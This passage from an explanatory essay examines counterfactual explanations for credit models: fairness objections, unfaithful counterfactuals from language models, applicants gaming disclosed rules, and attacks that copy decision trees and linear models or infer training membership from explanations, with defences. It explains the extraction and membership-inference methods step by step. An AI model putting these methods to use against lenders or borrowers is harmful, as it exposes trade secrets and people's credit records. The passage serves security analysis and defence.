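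Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart make a more basic objection in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). They argue that social categories such as race and gender often cannot be varied as a counterfactual requires. Being a woman affects a person's education, work and treatment by others, so it is unclear who "the same applicant, but male" would be. A counterfactual that keeps her career and income the same leaves out much of what it means to be a man or a woman in her society, but one that changes them too describes someone else.

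This is a serious problem for the more demanding question, but less so for Sokol and Flach's. Their explanation can be understood as a claim about the model's input, that the output would have been different if this field had contained another code. That claim is true or false whatever gender is, and a lender whose model changes its decision because of the field is accountable for that. This reply works only because the claim is so narrow. It doesn't cover proxies, which may do more harm in practice than a model that openly uses an applicant's sex.

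### Counterfactuals from language models

Sokol and Flach's method extracts counterfactuals from a decision tree, so it cannot be applied directly to language models. A language model that refuses a loan can also give a counterfactual when asked, but that answer is newly generated text and may misdescribe the model's behaviour.

Harry Mayne and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). They had language models make predictions and then edit the input to get a different prediction. The edits usually worked but were far larger than necessary, so they revealed little about where the decision would switch. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the models typically changed too little, and the prediction stayed the same.

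A lender can catch the second kind of failure by giving the changed application back to the model. An unnecessarily large change is harder to detect, because the lender has to search for a smaller one that also works. It could also hide the faults that counterfactuals can help find. If a language model had the same gap in its accepted loan sizes as the German tree, it might suggest asking for £300 instead of £836. That would be correct, but nobody would learn that the model would also accept £900.

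## Gaming a credit model and copying it from its explanations

The German tree refused an applicant who requested £836, but the same applicant could ask for about £47 more and get the loan. The applicant's finances would be no different, and the larger loan would be slightly harder to repay. Sokol and Flach's own example of such gaming is the savings account, which an applicant might close or leave off the form. With the savings codes labelled correctly, an applicant would instead game the model by opening an account and putting a small sum in it.

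They also see a "fine line" between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, call the two formally equivalent. Both are found by searching for the input closest to the original that gives a desired output. The motives differ, because an attacker wants the model to make a mistake, but the calculation is the same whether or not the new output is correct. If the model accepts an applicant who has paid off real debts, that decision may well be correct. But a request for £883 carries almost the same risk as one for £836, so either the refusal or the acceptance was probably a mistake.

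### Gaming and real improvement

Some changes that get an applicant accepted also make them a better borrower. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, give the example of a bank that tells a customer she will get a loan if she cuts her credit card debt by 20%. If she does, she pays less interest and is more likely to repay the loan, so the bank gains too.

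In their model, the bank chooses the explanation, and the customer follows it only if the loan is worth the effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loan is worth 1 to her. Cutting her debt by 10% would take 0.3 in effort on the same scale and raise her chance of repaying to 82%, while cutting it by 20% would take 0.7 and raise the chance to 90%. She would accept either, so the bank suggests the 20% cut, which is better for the bank but harder for her. In experiments on real lending and credit card data, explanations chosen this way earned the decision maker more than several alternatives did.

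This result assumes that someone who changes her record will then repay as often as people who already had such a record, which rules out gaming. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge this and cite earlier work arguing that nobody can tell gaming from improvement without knowing the causal relationships among the features and the outcome.

The best evidence on whether people game a disclosed rule comes from a field experiment in Kenya that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight describe in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They recruited 1,557 people to install an app that recorded how they used their phones, as Kenyan lending apps do to calculate credit scores. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they offered cash instead. In some weeks, for example, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as high earners. Some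 participants knew only this goal, while others saw the exact rule and a calculator for trying out different behaviour.

The rule for income added 0.625 US cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. Compared with weeks without a challenge, people who knew only the goal made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. People who saw the rule made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. These four estimates are noisy, and none is statistically significant on its own. Disclosure had a clearer effect on accuracy. Across three rules, for income, intelligence and phone activity, it raised the typical error in the payments from $4.00 to $4.93, or 23%.

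Björkegren and colleagues also tested rules designed to withstand gaming. To find out how hard each behaviour is to change, they first paid participants to change one at a time, for instance 3 shillings for every text sent. Texts were much easier to change than calls. They then chose the weights that would predict best after people had responded to them. In the rule for income, the weight on outgoing texts shrank from −0.395 to −0.107, while the weight on calls only shrank from 0.625 to 0.542. When participants could see the robust rules, the typical error was $4.31, about 8% more than when the ordinary rules were kept secret.

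These figures come from the 2020 version of the study, since retitled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026). Participants saw the whole rule, which is much more than one counterfactual discloses, so a lender that gives short explanations might lose less accuracy. But applicants may try harder to get a loan than participants did to win a week's prize, which could make the loss larger.

Gaming is less of a risk to a lender if its model rewards real improvement. The lender can remove the gap in accepted loan sizes by requiring the model to be monotonic, and the Kenyan results suggest it can also give less weight to features that are easy to change. But some features can look better without any real improvement. For example, the number of accounts with a balance also falls when an applicant merges several debts into one. The FICO tree uses two such features.

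### What a long explanation discloses

Both appear in the paper's longest explanation, which names four conditions that would together have changed a rating from "Bad" to "Good". Together with the two shorter explanations from the same tree, it discloses five distinct thresholds:

| Feature | Applicant's value | Value for "Good" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instalment accounts with a balance, such as a car loan | 3 | at most 2 | long |
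| Revolving accounts with a balance, such as a credit card | 5 | at most 2 | long |
| Overdue accounts with a derogatory public record | 2 | 0 | long and short |
| Loans taken in the last 12 months | 5 | at most 2 | long |
| Satisfactory accounts | 20 | at most 10 | short |

All five features are whole numbers, so a reader learns exactly where five of the tree's thresholds lie. The reader doesn't learn the order of the tests, any other tests on the path, any further thresholds for the same features, or the size of the tree, and so can't tell from the paper whether these five thresholds are most of the model or a small part of it.

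The long explanation may also disclose more than the applicant needed. In one of the short explanations, having no overdue accounts was enough for a "Good" rating. If this is the same applicant, the other three conditions were unnecessary, but they revealed three thresholds. Sokol and Flach point out that revealing all of a person's counterfactuals makes the model easier to steal.

The information that counterfactuals leak depends on the type of model. Counterfactuals for a decision tree leak its exact splits. A nearest-neighbour model classifies a new case by the most similar past cases, and Sokol and Flach say that its counterfactuals leak training data points, which in lending would be other customers' records. They say that a support vector machine could leak the training cases nearest to its boundary, which it uses to draw that boundary. The last two claims depend on how the program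 finds its counterfactuals. A program that returns a real past case with the other decision exposes someone's record, but one that calculates the closest point across the boundary usually returns a point somewhere between real cases.

### How few explanations are enough to copy a model

Sokol and Flach left open how many explanations someone would need to steal a model ("model extraction"). Researchers have since found exact answers for two types of model.

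Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, recover decision trees by repeatedly dividing the possible inputs. Suppose an attacker wants to map the German tree's decisions for loans of up to £1,285, with everything else in the application fixed. The attacker first queries the midpoint, roughly £642, and learns that the tree accepts it and that the closest refused amount is just above £663. The attacker cuts the range there and treats each part in the same way. A query in the lower part finds no refusals. In the upper part, the tree accepts the midpoint, £974, and the closest refusal is at £883, so the attacker cuts again there. Two more queries confirm that the remaining parts contain no further changes, which brings the total to five queries for both thresholds.

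With several features, the attacker starts with one box containing every possible input. Each query either finds a threshold, which cuts a box in two, or confirms that the whole box has the same decision. In the worst case, a cut on one feature leaves all the thresholds on the other features in both halves. Five splits on five different features then produce 2⁵ = 32 boxes, which take 31 queries to separate and 32 to confirm, or 63 in total. An attacker who already knew the tree and only had to verify it could need as few as 11 queries. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that divides the inputs in this way has a better worst case.

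This limit rises steeply with the number of features. With one split per feature, ten features could take 2,047 queries, and FICO's 23 features could take almost 17 million.

Their experiments needed far fewer queries. One used COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants in the United States, to train random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Forests of 100 trees had about 6,855 nodes on average, but the attack copied them perfectly with about 130 queries. The number is this low partly because the trees in a large forest are largely redundant and partly because this version of COMPAS has only five features, so 130 queries may not be enough for a forest trained on the FICO data.

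Linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, can be even easier to copy. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of counterfactuals needed depends on how the lender measures the distance between two applicants.

With ordinary straight-line distance, one counterfactual is enough to recover a flat decision boundary. The shortest route to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the route's direction gives the relative weights of the features. Suppose a refused applicant has the values 2 and 1 on two features, and the closest counterfactual has 4 and 2. The changes are 2 and 1, so the first feature has twice the weight of the second. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, so the threshold is 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10. The attacker also needs one ordinary decision to know which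 side of the boundary is accepted, and here the refusal provides it.

The result applies to any differentiable distance measure, meaning one with no sharp corners. The sum of the absolute changes in all features does have corners, and with that measure there is always a closest counterfactual that changes only one feature. This reveals much less about the other weights, so the attack needs *p* + 1 counterfactuals, where *p* is the number of features. A linear model with FICO's 23 features would require 24. Explanations that change few features are easier to read and also reveal less about a linear model.

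### Whether a lender would answer such queries

Both attacks require each counterfactual to be the closest one possible. The attack on trees also requires that the attacker can choose inputs freely and restrict each search to a particular box. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *CUTPURSE* that deployed services rarely meet this last condition.

An ordinary lender would probably not meet the others either. The FICO features come from a credit record, so an applicant can't submit one application with 3 instalment accounts and another with 2. An attacker would have to recruit real people with suitable records. The loan amount is an exception, because applicants choose it. A public simulator that lets people enter any details would be much more exposed, and so would Sokol and Flach's Glass-Box, whose users could change an applicant's details and keep asking for explanations.

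The attack on linear models works from almost any starting point, so in principle a single honest applicant's explanation could be enough to copy the model. But with straight-line distance, the explanation would change every feature that has any weight, often by a fractional amount, and a lender would not tell an applicant to have 2.7 fewer credit cards. Otto and colleagues also assume that features can take any value, but many of FICO's are whole numbers.

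An attacker can make an imperfect copy of a model from less exact answers. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) describe an attack in which the attacker trained a new model on ordinary and counterfactual cases from the original. On census data, the copy agreed with the original on about 93% of inputs after 1,000 queries. The attacker needed to know only how common each value of each feature was.

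Refusing to explain decisions doesn't prevent copying. An attacker who knows that the tree refuses £836 and accepts £1,000 can keep testing the midpoint and find the £883 threshold to within a pound in eight queries. One counterfactual would reveal the threshold immediately. Magara and colleagues use this kind of search in an attack that needs no explanations. On data with continuous features, its copies agreed with the original model 7 percentage points more often than copies from an earlier attack that used explanations. Those explanations ranked features by importance or gave ranges of values, so the comparison doesn't show that counterfactuals are equally unnecessary. The attacker also saw the model's probabilities, which a lender doesn't have to disclose.

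### Finding people in the training data

Explanations can also reveal whether a model was trained on a particular person's record. This is called membership inference. A model often fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so the distance from a person's record to the nearest counterfactual may depend on whether that record was in the training data.

Oksuz and colleagues report that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on the FICO data. With one method of generating counterfactuals, the attack had an AUC of 0.679. This is the probability that it scores a random member of the training data higher than a random non-member, so guessing would give 0.5. When the attack was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of non-members, it correctly flagged 5.13% of members. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it would flag about 51 members and 10 non-members, so about five in six of the people flagged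 would be members. But if there were only 100 members and still 1,000 non-members, it would flag about 5 members and 10 non-members.

The same attack did little better than guessing in several settings with census and diabetes data, so the danger depends on the data, the model and how the program generates explanations. A lender can't assume its explanations are safe because another lender's were, but the FICO result doesn't mean that most borrowers are at risk.

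Sokol and Flach's format creates a simpler privacy problem. Their FICO explanations include the applicant's current values, such as "instead of being 2", so anyone who obtains an explanation learns part of that person's credit history without attacking the model.

### Defences and their costs

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. The risk depends on what the explanation reveals, how the attacker gets it, what the attacker wants and what they already know. Several defences bear on counterfactuals:

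| Defence | What it protects | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of queries | the model | attacks with few queries look like normal use, and attackers can use several identities |
| Give fewer or less varied counterfactuals | the model | applicants get fewer options |
| Add noise when generating counterfactuals | the model | explanations become less useful |
| Add noise when training the model | the training data | predictions and explanations can get worse, and attackers can still copy the model |
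| Restrict access to stored explanations | the applicant's data | it doesn't help once an applicant has shared the explanation |

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez also use the second defence, capping the number of different explanations so that nobody can reconstruct the whole policy by posing as different customers. A lender legally required to explain its decisions can use such a cap, but it can't protect a trade secret by refusing to give any explanations.

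Noise is risky if it makes an explanation false. An applicant who is told that £700 would be accepted, when the real threshold is £663, will apply again and be rejected. A lender can avoid this by only suggesting amounts below the threshold, such as £650. This advice is correct and hides the exact threshold, but the applicant may borrow £13 less than the model would have allowed. Robust counterfactuals also stay some distance inside the accepted region. Otto and colleagues found that they double the number of queries needed to copy a linear model, provided the attacker knows that distance. This adds very little protection to a model that an attacker could otherwise copy with one counterfactual and one ordinary decision.

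Sokol and Flach asked everyone who develops an explanation method to also publish a critical evaluation of its privacy and security implications and discuss how to reduce the risks. They did not propose a defence of their own. A year later, they turned their request into a template called *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2020). Developers use it to describe a method under five headings: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. The safety section covers what explanations leak about the model and its data, and how people could misuse them.

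A developer can complete such a sheet without measuring anything. Oksuz and colleagues ask for more specific evidence, including the number of queries and a comparison with the same attack run without explanations. For the two credit trees, a developer would count how many thresholds an attacker could find from explanations and how many from the decisions alone.
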